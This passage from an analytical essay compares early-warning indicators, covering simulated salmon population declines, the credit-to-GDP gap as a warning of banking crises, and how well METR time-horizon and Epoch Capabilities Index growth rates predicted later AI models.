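With very little noise of either kind, all twenty indicators had AUCs above 0.9. But as d'Eon-Eggertson points out in the thesis, many of the simulated populations either collapsed or clearly did not, which made them easy to classify. The differences between indicators therefore matter more than the absolute scores.

Those differences appeared as the noise increased. The thesis gives these approximate losses of AUC:

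| Change in noise | Most indicators | Recent-rate indicators (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Process variation from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Observation error from 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Three other indicators lost about 0.2 from process variation. Two of them measure current abundance with a single raw count, and the third uses unsmoothed data from only every fourth year. Early-baseline indicators generally did best, and four of them (indicators 4, 6, 9 and 20) did so consistently. Indicators with a maximum baseline were usually less reliable.

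Miscounting does so much harm to the recent-rate indicators because it can make a stable population appear to fall as fast as one in serious decline. A population that declines steadily by 90% over 64 years falls by only about 35% in any 12-year window. If the observation-error variance is 0.3, an ordinary line fitted to 12 unsmoothed counts of a stable population will show a fall of at least 42% about one time in six. The slope of a line fitted to 52 counts is about nine times as precise, so it would usually put the 12-year change of a stable population within about 6% of zero.

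Extra years of data help less against process variation, because it consists of real changes in the population that carry over to the next generation. No indicator can predict the chance events that will affect the fish after the assessment.

Indicators 4 and 20 were both among the best. One measures the extent of change and the other a rate, but both use the same fitted line. The recent-rate indicators therefore seem to fail because they use only 12 years of data, not because they measure a rate. d'Eon-Eggertson and colleagues recommend fitting the Red List's three-generation decline to the whole record whenever there is any noise, as there is in any real population. The IUCN guidelines of the time reserved this method for populations that fluctuate wildly or go through long cycles.

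### Runs of good and bad years

Real conditions often persist from one year to the next. Across the 64 sockeye populations, autocorrelation ranged from −0.21 to 0.77, with a mean of 0.31. If φ is 0.5, a good year with an ε of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the next year and 0.1 to the year after. A few good years in a row can look like a trend, especially in a window of only 12 years.

High autocorrelation lowered the AUC of every indicator, and again it hurt the two recent-rate indicators most. The advantage of early baselines grew as φ rose. Adding a lot of observation error barely changed this pattern.

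Higher φ may hurt the indicators partly because it adds noise. The researchers changed φ while keeping the variance of u(t) fixed, but the total variance of ε is σu² / (1 − φ²), which is about 2.3 times as large at φ = 0.75 as at φ = 0. A test that held the total variance constant would show more clearly how much harm persistence does by itself.

### A limit on false warnings

AUC averages over all trigger levels, but a manager has to use one. If a manager accepts false warnings for at most 10% of the populations that are not declining, and the observation-error variance is 0.3, d'Eon-Eggertson and colleagues calculated that indicator 2, the smoothed recent rate, would miss about 40% of true declines, while indicator 4, the smoothed decline since the first year, would miss slightly under 5%.

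In 100 declining populations, that means about 40 misses compared with fewer than five, with the same limit on false warnings. The manager could also reduce the misses by paying for better counts or by accepting more false warnings. In the thesis, lowering the limit on false warnings to 1% raised the misses to about 65% for indicator 2 and 21% for indicator 4.

The example combines a lot of observation error with a process variation of only 0.01. Few of the measured sockeye populations are like this, and most have much more process variation and much less observation error. The example is closer to the records of other animals. For a typical sockeye population, the gap between the two indicators could be quite different.

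### Choosing a trigger level when the errors have different costs

The same researchers also let managers treat one error as worse than the other, expressed as a ratio between the error rates. For a manager who considers a miss twice as bad as a false positive, they looked for the trigger level at which the miss rate is half the false positive rate. That trigger level is lower than the one at which the two rates are equal.

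The rule ignores how common declines are, which also affects the total harm. In an example from the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program* (2005), finding a disease early adds 0.5 years of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease, raising the true positive rate by one percentage point finds one more sick person, a gain of 0.5 years. Raising the false positive rate by one point wrongly flags nine more of the 900 healthy people, a loss of 0.45 years. Lowering the trigger level is therefore worthwhile as long as the true positive rate rises by more than 0.9 points for each point the false positive rate rises.

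If only 1% of people have the disease, the true positive rate has to rise by 9.9 points for each extra point of false positives. In general, the required rise is:

(harm of a false warning / harm of a miss) × (number of safe cases / number of dangerous cases)

On a smooth ROC curve, the best trigger level is the point where the slope equals this number. When danger is rare, that slope is steep and the best trigger level gives few warnings, unless a miss does far more harm than a false warning.

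The best type of indicator for the simulated salmon seldom depended on the relative importance given to false warnings and misses. d'Eon-Eggertson lists the best indicator for nine weightings, which range from treating a false warning as one-fifth as important as a miss to treating it as five times as important. With an observation error of 0.5, low process variation and no autocorrelation, indicator 4 was best at all nine weightings.

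But when process variation and autocorrelation were both 0.5 and there was no observation error, indicators with a maximum baseline performed best at eight of the nine weightings. Indicator 7, which measures decline from the highest single year, was best at seven of those eight. Those levels of variation and autocorrelation are within the range of real sockeye populations. The paper's claim that early baselines remained best under high autocorrelation is therefore too strong, although all nine results come from the same simulated conditions and could share the same chance variation.

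### When the indicator and the outcome share the same years

The success of early baselines also depends on how the researchers defined later status, which was the change from years 9–12 to years 73–76. An early-baseline indicator computed in year 64 uses data from years 13 to 64, which is most of the same period, so much of the change it appears to predict has already happened.

A population might fall from 100,000 to 5,000 spawners by year 50 and then grow to 8,000 by the end of the run. It would have declined by 92% over the whole run, so an early-baseline warning in year 50 would count as correct. Porszt and colleagues scored only the years after each assessment, so under their method the same warning would be false, because the population grew by 60% after it.

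This overlap could produce a large advantage by itself. Suppose every yearly change were pure chance, so no indicator could predict anything. In year 64, the change since year 12 would have a correlation of 0.90 with the change from year 12 to year 76, because it covers 52 of those 64 years (√(52/64) = 0.90). The change over the previous 12 years would have a correlation of only 0.43 (√(12/64)). Neither would be correlated with the change after year 64.

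d'Eon-Eggertson and colleagues chose this outcome on purpose. They wanted to know whether an assessment reflects a population's long-term trend, including the years that follow it. That is useful for deciding whether a population is depleted, but it is a different question from whether the decline will continue. The overlap can't be the whole explanation for the success of early baselines, which also beat the recent rate on the real records, where the study scored only later years. But the simulation does not show how large their advantage would be in a real forecast.

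The model also gives long records an advantage by keeping each population's productivity *a* the same for all 76 years, so data from year 13 are as relevant to the underlying trend as data from year 60. In the real river, fishing fell sharply after 1995, and managers respond to declines in ways the model does not include. AI progress can also change speed permanently, for example after the discovery of a better training method, and a line fitted to the whole record would be slow to show the change.

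The simulation also doesn't test what happens when people choose where a record begins. Fournier (2019) points out that researchers are more likely to start studying a population when it is plentiful, so regression to the mean will make many records show a decline. In the simulation, every record began in year 13, whether fish were plentiful or scarce. Most populations started above the level where they would settle, so they tended to shrink, but the study counted any fall after years 9–12 as part of the real decline.

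### Ten-year windows in other species

Connors, Cooper and colleagues (2014) ran a related simulation in *The false classification of extinction risk in noisy environments* to measure how often noise makes a stable population appear to decline or hides a real decline. At noise levels typical of the species they examined, with a 30% trigger level and a ten-year window, they expected false warnings about 40% of the time and misses about 60% of the time.

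With a miss rate of 60%, the indicator had a true positive rate of 40%, the same as its false positive rate, so it did no better than chance. Misses and false positives were both less common with higher trigger levels, with longer windows, and when the model included crowding, which pulls a population back towards its usual size.

Using more of the data within a window can also reduce false warnings, but it can miss more real declines. d'Eon-Eggertson describes an earlier simulation by Wilson, Kendall and Possingham, who compared several ways to detect a decline. Comparing just two counts missed 5% of small declines but gave false warnings half the time. Fitting a line to all the counts, or using a model that separates the two kinds of noise, cut false warnings to between 3% and 14% but missed between 33% and 75% of small declines.

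These simulations measure how often a warning is right, but not whether it comes early enough. *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk of range-shifting species* examines warning time in its own simulations. The Red List criterion based on an estimated probability of extinction gave later warnings than the one based on a projected decline in numbers. The probability criterion's warnings came too late for every species, especially those at greatest risk, because the estimated risk stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply as the population collapsed.

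## The credit-to-GDP gap as a warning of banking crises

A banking system is often in danger after lending has grown unusually fast. Once households and companies have borrowed too much, a modest fall in income or rise in interest rates can leave many of them unable to repay, and the banks take the losses. Regulators therefore compare the amount of credit in an economy with a historical baseline and treat a large excess as a warning.

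The best-known measure of this excess is the credit-to-GDP gap, which Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe proposed in a 2002 paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. The gap is the total debt of households and non-financial companies, as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 142%, the gap is 8 percentage points.

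### A slow-moving baseline

This baseline moves, unlike the fixed early baselines of the salmon indicators. Credit tends to rise relative to GDP as financial systems develop, and a steady rise of this kind should not produce decades of warnings. It becomes part of the trend, so the gap widens only when the ratio of credit to GDP rises faster than the trend.

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter. Given a series of values y(1) to y(T), here the quarterly credit-to-GDP ratio, the filter finds the trend g(1) to g(T) that makes this sum as small as possible:

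Σ [y(t) − g(t)]² + λ × Σ [(g(t) − g(t−1)) − (g(t−1) − g(t−2))]²

The first part is large when the trend is far from the data. The second is large when the trend's slope keeps changing, and the smoothing value λ sets how heavily those changes count. If λ is zero, the trend copies the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line.

Economists who study ordinary business cycles in quarterly data use a λ of 1,600, while the credit gap uses 400,000. Suppose the slope of the trend changes once, by 0.1 percentage points a quarter. With a λ of 1,600, this adds 16 to the sum, as much as if the trend missed the data by 4 points in a single quarter. With a λ of 400,000, it adds 4,000, as much as if the trend missed the data by 10 points in every quarter for ten years, so the credit trend bends very little.

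Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, give two reasons for setting the filter's smoothing parameter, λ, to 400,000 instead of the usual 1,600. Credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, and a standard rule multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio (1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600, or roughly 400,000). This value also gave the best crisis forecasts in an earlier comparison, so past crises helped to justify the baseline.

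### Trends that contain the future

The rule against using later data applies to the trend too. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) illustrates this with American share prices. In early 2009 nobody could know that prices were about to recover strongly, so a trend computed then shows much of the crash as permanent, while one computed years later shows it as a temporary dip. To avoid this hindsight, analysts use a one-sided filter, which means they run the filter again each quarter and keep only the last value of the trend.

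Using later data to estimate the trend would hardly have improved the credit-to-GDP gap's warnings. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared the one-sided gap with one whose trend also used later data. The gap that used later data did better only in the last year before a crisis, and did much worse at longer lead times. One likely reason is that a trend fitted with later data curves up towards the peak of the boom, which shrinks the gap in the years before the peak.

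These tests are not fully real-time, because they use today's corrected statistics instead of the figures governments first published. An earlier study of US data found that such corrections changed the gap much less than later revisions of the trend did.

### Which quarters count

Drehmann and Yetman tested credit gaps on 34 systemic banking crises in 42 economies between 1980 and 2017, with a separate AUC for each lead time from one to twelve quarters. If a country's crisis began in the third quarter of 2008, the test of a six-quarter lead time would sort its record like this:

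| Quarters | Treatment |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2007 | Dangerous case |
| The other 11 quarters in the three years before the crisis | Left out |
| The crisis and the post-crisis period | Left out |
| All other quarters | Safe cases |

Including the crisis quarters would distort the result. The ratio stays high after a crisis begins because households and companies take years to reduce their debts and GDP often falls. Counting those quarters as safe would make every warning in them false, even though the crisis had already begun. Leaving them out loses little, since a regulator doesn't need a warning during a crisis. The other 11 quarters are left out because a warning five quarters before a crisis isn't false, but it doesn't show how well the indicator works six quarters ahead.

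Drehmann and Yetman also left out crises they classed as imported from abroad, including Switzerland's in 2008. This exclusion is harder to defend. Domestic credit can't be expected to predict such crises, but regulators still have to protect banks from them and don't know in advance where the next crisis will start. The published AUCs therefore probably make domestic indicators look more useful than they are.

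Each test has at most 34 dangerous quarters and thousands of safe ones, and neighbouring quarters are not independent. Most of the AUCs have standard errors of about 0.04 or 0.05, so small differences between indicators mean little.

### Timing, stability and the cost of debt

Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, argue that regulators need more from an indicator than a high AUC. The first requirement is timing. A warning must come early enough for new rules to take effect, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, asks for at least two to three years' notice. But the warning should not come much earlier than necessary, because the rules have costs and may lose political support before the danger arrives.

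The second requirement is stability. Regulators tend to wait for a clear trend before they act, so an indicator that keeps switching between warning and no warning is little use to them. Drehmann and Juselius computed the AUC at each lead time and checked whether the signal reversed direction as the crisis approached. They also wanted indicators to be easy to interpret, since officials may ignore a forecast they don't understand.

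Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compare six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, at lead times from 20 quarters down to one: the credit gap, credit growth, GDP growth, house-price growth, banks' reliance on less stable funding, and the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. The credit gap had the highest AUC from five years to two years before a crisis, and the debt service ratio had the highest at shorter lead times. The other four did worse and often failed the stability test.

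The debt service ratio rises later than the credit-to-GDP gap because it responds to interest rates. *Do debt service costs affect macroeconomic and financial stability?* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) gives the example of a borrower who earns 2,500 Swiss francs a month and has a 20-year mortgage of 150,000 francs. The payments take 30% of the borrower's income at 2% interest and 40% at 5%. Before past crises, debt built up steadily for years, while rising interest rates added most to the burden in the last year or two.

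The 2012 article also gives results by trigger level for 27 countries. The trigger levels below are percentage points above a 15-year average for the debt service ratio, and above the HP trend for the gap. The false positive rates are calculated from the article's ratios of false to correct warnings.

| Indicator and trigger level | False positive rate | Crises caught in the last year before | Second-last year | Third-last year |
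|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt service ratio, 2.5 | 23% | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| Debt service ratio, 4 | 10% | 80% | 68% | 56% |
| Debt service ratio, 6 | 3% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Credit gap, 8.5 | 21% | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Credit gap, 14 | 12% | 60% | 48% | 52% |

These figures give only weak support for preferring the gap three years ahead. At the lowest trigger levels, the gap caught 72% of crises three years ahead, against 68% for the debt service ratio. All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests a sample of 25 crises and a difference of only one crisis between the two indicators. At stricter trigger levels, 4 for the debt service ratio and 14 for the gap, the debt service ratio caught more crises in all three years, with fewer false positives. The case for the gap at long lead times therefore depends on the later comparison, which went back five years before each crisis.

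The debt service figures are also partly estimates. Average lending rates were available for only 12 countries and about a decade, so Drehmann and Juselius estimated the rest from short-term interest rates and assumed that the typical length of loans in each country stayed constant.

Even the stricter trigger level for the gap would produce many false warnings. Suppose a country has one crisis every 25 years, or 100 quarters. If the test leaves out the 12 quarters before the crisis and the eight quarters from its start, 80 safe quarters remain. A false positive rate of 12% means false warnings in about ten of them, or about two and a half years for every crisis.

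### Credit growth without a trend

Evidence that credit growth precedes crises does not depend on the HP filter. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2009) assembled records for 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite this work as evidence that unusually strong credit growth tends to come before crises. The records include crises under very different banking systems. They also show that financial-sector leverage rose strongly in the second half of the twentieth century, which is a reason not to compare modern credit with a fixed nineteenth-century baseline.

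Later researchers often used the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over about five years. This measure doesn't require a filter or a value of λ, but researchers still have to choose the length of the window.

### The dispute over the filter

The economist James Hamilton objects that the HP filter creates patterns absent from the data. His main example is a random walk, a series in which each change is pure chance. The filter computes each trend value from many neighbouring observations, so the deviations from the trend rise and fall in a partly predictable way even when the original series does not. He found that past changes in American share prices and consumer spending did little to predict future changes, but after filtering, both series appeared highly predictable from their own past and from each other.

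Hamilton also doubts the usual values of λ. The HP filter is the ideal method under one statistical model, which also lets λ be estimated from the data. For common economic series the estimates were around 1 or lower, and a trend with a λ of 1 would follow the data almost exactly.

He proposes to define the gap as a forecast error instead. For credit, the analyst uses four neighbouring quarterly values to predict the ratio five years later:

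y(t+20) = β₀ + β₁y(t) + β₂y(t−1) + β₃y(t−2) + β₄y(t−3) + v(t+20)

The error v is the part of today's ratio that its values five years ago did not predict. When the record is short, Hamilton suggests using the five-year change in the ratio instead.

Drehmann and Yetman accept his criticisms but think the choice should depend on which baseline predicts crises best. Their AUCs for the credit-to-GDP ratio, all using only data up to the quarter in question, include these:

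| Baseline | 12 quarters before | 8 quarters | 4 quarters | 1 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP trend | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Value five years earlier | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Hamilton's regression | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

This answers the objection about false patterns well. Those patterns would mislead someone studying the shape of credit cycles, but they can't produce a high AUC on their own, because the crisis dates don't come from the filter and the one-sided trend uses no later data. A gap made up only of false patterns would have an AUC near 0.5.

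The results give much weaker support for using the HP filter. The difference between the HP trend and the five-year change was never statistically significant. In *Measuring the Credit Gap*, Hamilton and Leff (2020) repeated the test starting in 1995 instead of 1980, and the five-year change performed slightly better.

The regression did badly because it had too little data. Its first run for the United States estimated five coefficients from 18 overlapping observations. When Drehmann and Yetman estimated the coefficients from the whole record, the regression generally had the highest AUC, by up to 0.04. A researcher who tested only the full-record version would have recommended a method that performed poorly with the data regulators had at the time. For Spain after 1999, the real-time and full-record versions of the gap were slightly negatively correlated.

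Re-estimating the regression every quarter caused part of the problem. Coefficients estimated once, from the first 40 quarters, gave better warnings than coefficients updated every quarter, even though the updated ones used more data. Each update changes what counts as normal, so a 5-point gap may not mean the same thing in 1985 as in 1995, and a single trigger level no longer works for both. Hamilton and Leff would want about 40 years of data before trusting the regression, and few countries had that much for most of the test.

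They also question whether the test was really out of sample, since researchers had favoured the HP gap partly because it had matched earlier crises. Drehmann and Yetman's results for 2000 to 2017 partly answer this. Borio and Lowe had proposed the gap before the 2008 global crisis, and it was still the best measure, or statistically tied with the best, in this later half of the record. But that half includes only 15 crises.

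Hamilton and Leff found that the HP gap did far worse with the usual λ of 1,600 than with 400,000. At 400,000, the trend is so close to a straight line that an actual straight line, refitted every quarter, gave slightly better warnings. They do not think a straight line describes credit well, and a standard statistical test rejected it for 34 of the 42 countries. The line can still be a useful baseline for warnings even if it describes the data poorly, but such a poor description gives no reason to expect the ratio to return to the line.

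Jylhä and Lof (2022) found that the one-sided HP gap is nearly the same as the change in the ratio over the last 16 quarters, and that the two predict banking crises equally well. This happens when the ratio behaves much like a random walk, because a trend refitted every quarter follows the ratio closely. The gap therefore mostly measures recent growth, even though its trend is estimated from a long history. Recent rates predicted poorly for salmon, so the best window depends on how noisy the data are and how quickly danger builds up. Both also matter when analysts compare recent AI progress with an earlier trend.

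### Short records, breaks and falling GDP

A trend also depends on where the record begins. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis created 100 artificial credit records and computed the gap for each one twice, once with all the data and once without the first five years. Ten years after the shorter record began, the typical difference was under half a percentage point, but in a quarter of cases it reached about 4 points in either direction. The largest errors came from records that began near the peak or low point of a credit cycle. In the real data, some differences lasted 20 years, but the AUC was the same with and without the first five years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis recommend using the gap only after at least ten years of data.

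Changes in the statistics can similarly distort the gap. In 1998 Japan changed how it compiled its credit series, which caused a break of about 10 percentage points. In a simulation, the effect of such a jump on the gap took more than 20 years to disappear completely. Analysts therefore have to correct the old figures before they compute a trend.

The ratio can also rise because GDP falls, so it may give a warning in a recession even when credit isn't growing. Replacing current GDP with a five-year average reduces these false warnings but also lowers the AUC. Dividing credit by population instead worked well before 2000 but noticeably less well afterwards.

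### From the gap to bank capital

In 2010 the Basel Committee made the gap a common guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use to absorb losses in the bust that follows. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points or more. It rises linearly in between, so the suggested buffer is 1.25% at a gap of 6 points.

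The lower limit of 2 points is far below the trigger levels in the tests, where even 8.5 points gave many false warnings. This is easier to accept because a small gap leads to only a small buffer. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that one percentage point of extra capital reduces GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. At those rates, a false warning that led to the full buffer would reduce GDP by 0.25% to 0.5%.

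A policy that tried to stop every credit boom could cost more than the buffer does. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that many booms do not end in crisis and some are a healthy response to better economic prospects. The buffer is meant only to make banks safer if a boom ends badly.

National regulators do not have to follow the formula. The Bank of England introduced a framework with 18 core indicators, including the gap, and the Swiss, Norwegian and Indian central banks also look at other measures. Research supports using several indicators. O'Brien and Wosser (2018), in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, tested a model with several variables on 27 developed economies from 1980 to 2016, and its real-time estimates gave better warnings than any single indicator. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, report that credit,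 debt service and property-price indicators work better together than alone. The gap alone is still easier to calculate in every country and to explain to the public.

The gap has also been less reliable in some places than the overall AUC suggests. In the Netherlands, it gave warnings from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis didn't come until 2008. One reason is that a long boom eventually raises the trend, so the gap can shrink while debt remains high. In emerging economies, the gap predicted crises little better than chance more than three years ahead, although those samples had at most ten crises each.

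There is still little evidence on how well the gap has worked as an official guide. Of the 34 crises in Drehmann and Yetman's data, 19 came before 2000, and the data end in 2017. Official use of the gap will also make it harder to test. If a higher capital buffer prevents a crisis, the warning will count as false, although Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would call that a success.

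## Growth rates of METR time horizons checked against later models

For bank credit, the change over the last few years warned about as well as a trend fitted to a much longer record, but for salmon the longer record was clearly better. A similar comparison is now possible for AI. METR's March 2025 estimates of how fast AI abilities were growing supported a slow forecast based on all the data since 2019 and a fast one based on the most recent data, and later models show which was closer.

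### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, using 170 software and research tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes about eight hours. To get these times, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded.

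Each AI model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio.

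The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

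To estimate growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. The analyst has to choose the line's start date, which is the historical baseline.

### The forecasts after 20 months

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth may have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months.

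In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The table starts from a round figure of one hour in March 2025:

| Baseline | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Error | Forecast date for 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 7 hours | 3.7 times too low | December 2027 |
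| Since 2024 | 4 months | 32 hours | 1.2 times too high | October 2026 |

The fast growth rate was much closer than the slow one to what later models achieved. A developer who planned with the slow rate would have expected 13 more months than it had to put new safeguards in place before models reached a 27-hour time horizon.

The near match is partly luck, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 28 to 94 minutes, which would put the fast forecast anywhere between 15 and 50 hours. Starting from 50 minutes instead of an hour would give 27 hours, exactly the reported figure. At the slow rate, even starting from 94 minutes would give only 11 hours.

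The tasks had also changed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the November update added far longer tasks than those in the original set and more open-ended ones. The forecast and the result are therefore on different scales.

### How much the tasks matter

An earlier update shows how much a change of tasks can do. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measure, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. Here are the doubling times before and after:

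| Baseline | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the change, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, growth looks faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new versions of the test measure slightly different things.

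A second check of these rates starts with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. Over the following year, the doubling time since 2019 predicts growth to 19 hours, the one since 2023 to 37 hours, and the one since 2024 to 93 hours. The actual result was 27 hours, so the doubling time since 2024 gave by far the worst prediction. It would still predict 49 hours if the starting point were 2.8 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.5.

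Taken at face value, the published figures show growth slowing from a doubling every 3.3 months between March and November 2025 to one every five months in the next year. But Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks may give the same models shorter horizons than the old ones did. If so, the 27-hour figure would understate progress on the old scale, and the second check would make the fast rates look less accurate than they were and the slow rate from March 2025 look better than it was. There is good evidence that the March 2025 rate was too slow, but much weaker evidence about which of the faster rates was right.

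The scale could also have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through that easy stretch around when growth seemed to accelerate. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 9 minutes on the old tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of 56 minutes. An observer in March 2025 therefore had a reason to doubt the fast rate, though horizons kept growing quickly after models had left the easy stretch.

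Recent growth rates predicted poorly for salmon because a few good or bad years could hide the trend. For AI time horizons, the change over the short window was large compared with the measurement error. METR's intervals for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not overlap, even though the top of each interval is at least three times the bottom. The AI trend also seems to have changed speed, which makes older data misleading.

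### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

If the speed-up were only a quirk of METR's tasks, other measures shouldn't show it. But to compare models over several years, researchers need a measure that stays useful for longer than any single test. Early models score near zero on hard tests and later models score near 100% on easy ones, and researchers can't learn much about growth from scores at either extreme.

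Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, solves this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version with this formula for the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(j) × (θ(i) − b(j))))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and the discrimination a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

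METR's closely related method replaces the estimated difficulty b with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete the task, which gives the result in a unit people understand. This substitution requires the assumption that Nguyen and Fithian relaxed.

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It uses 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gain of 10 points is half the distance between those two models. A score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, and a growth rate in points per year depends on how the formula spaces the models.

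New results can also change old scores, because each difficulty estimate depends on every model tested on the benchmark. Using current scores to test past warnings would therefore introduce hindsight.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which description of past progress best predicted later models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

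Epoch AI tried eight curves for each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all others. For the third, a computer determined whether and where the line bent. The other five curved upwards at different speeds, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date.

To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to METR's horizon data up to January 2024 and used it to predict everything later. It then added the remaining observations one at a time, refitting the curve and making new predictions after each. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance. It also removed observations one at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether a different curve would score best.

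Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of speed would be hard to detect.

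The speed-up is therefore not just an artifact of METR's tasks, but the test makes it look easier to predict than it was. Nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because companies had not yet released any, and researchers knew where to divide the record only after progress had sped up. The time horizons also came from version 1.1, whose tasks METR chose in January 2026, so even the earliest forecasts used revised data. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

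Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models directly on such tasks. Abilities that are harder to check may have grown more slowly. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models interpret images poorly. Neither growth rate would be a safe guide to a threshold for biological weapons.

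### Forecast errors without an ROC curve

These tests measure how far a forecast was from the result, not how often a warning was right. Estimating true and false positive rates would require several cases that became dangerous and several that did not. Frontier AI has followed one rising trend, and there is no comparable AI industry in which progress stalled.

Dividing the trend into months would not help. If danger began at a horizon of 16 hours, all the safe months would come before all the dangerous ones, so any number that rises steadily, whether the time horizon or the calendar date, would have an AUC of 1.

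Using several measures adds less evidence than it seems to, because they track each other closely. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that Anthropic's version of the ECI explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon.

### The measurement ceiling

Locating a model's 50% point requires enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Version 1.1 of its test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human completion times for only five and estimated the rest.

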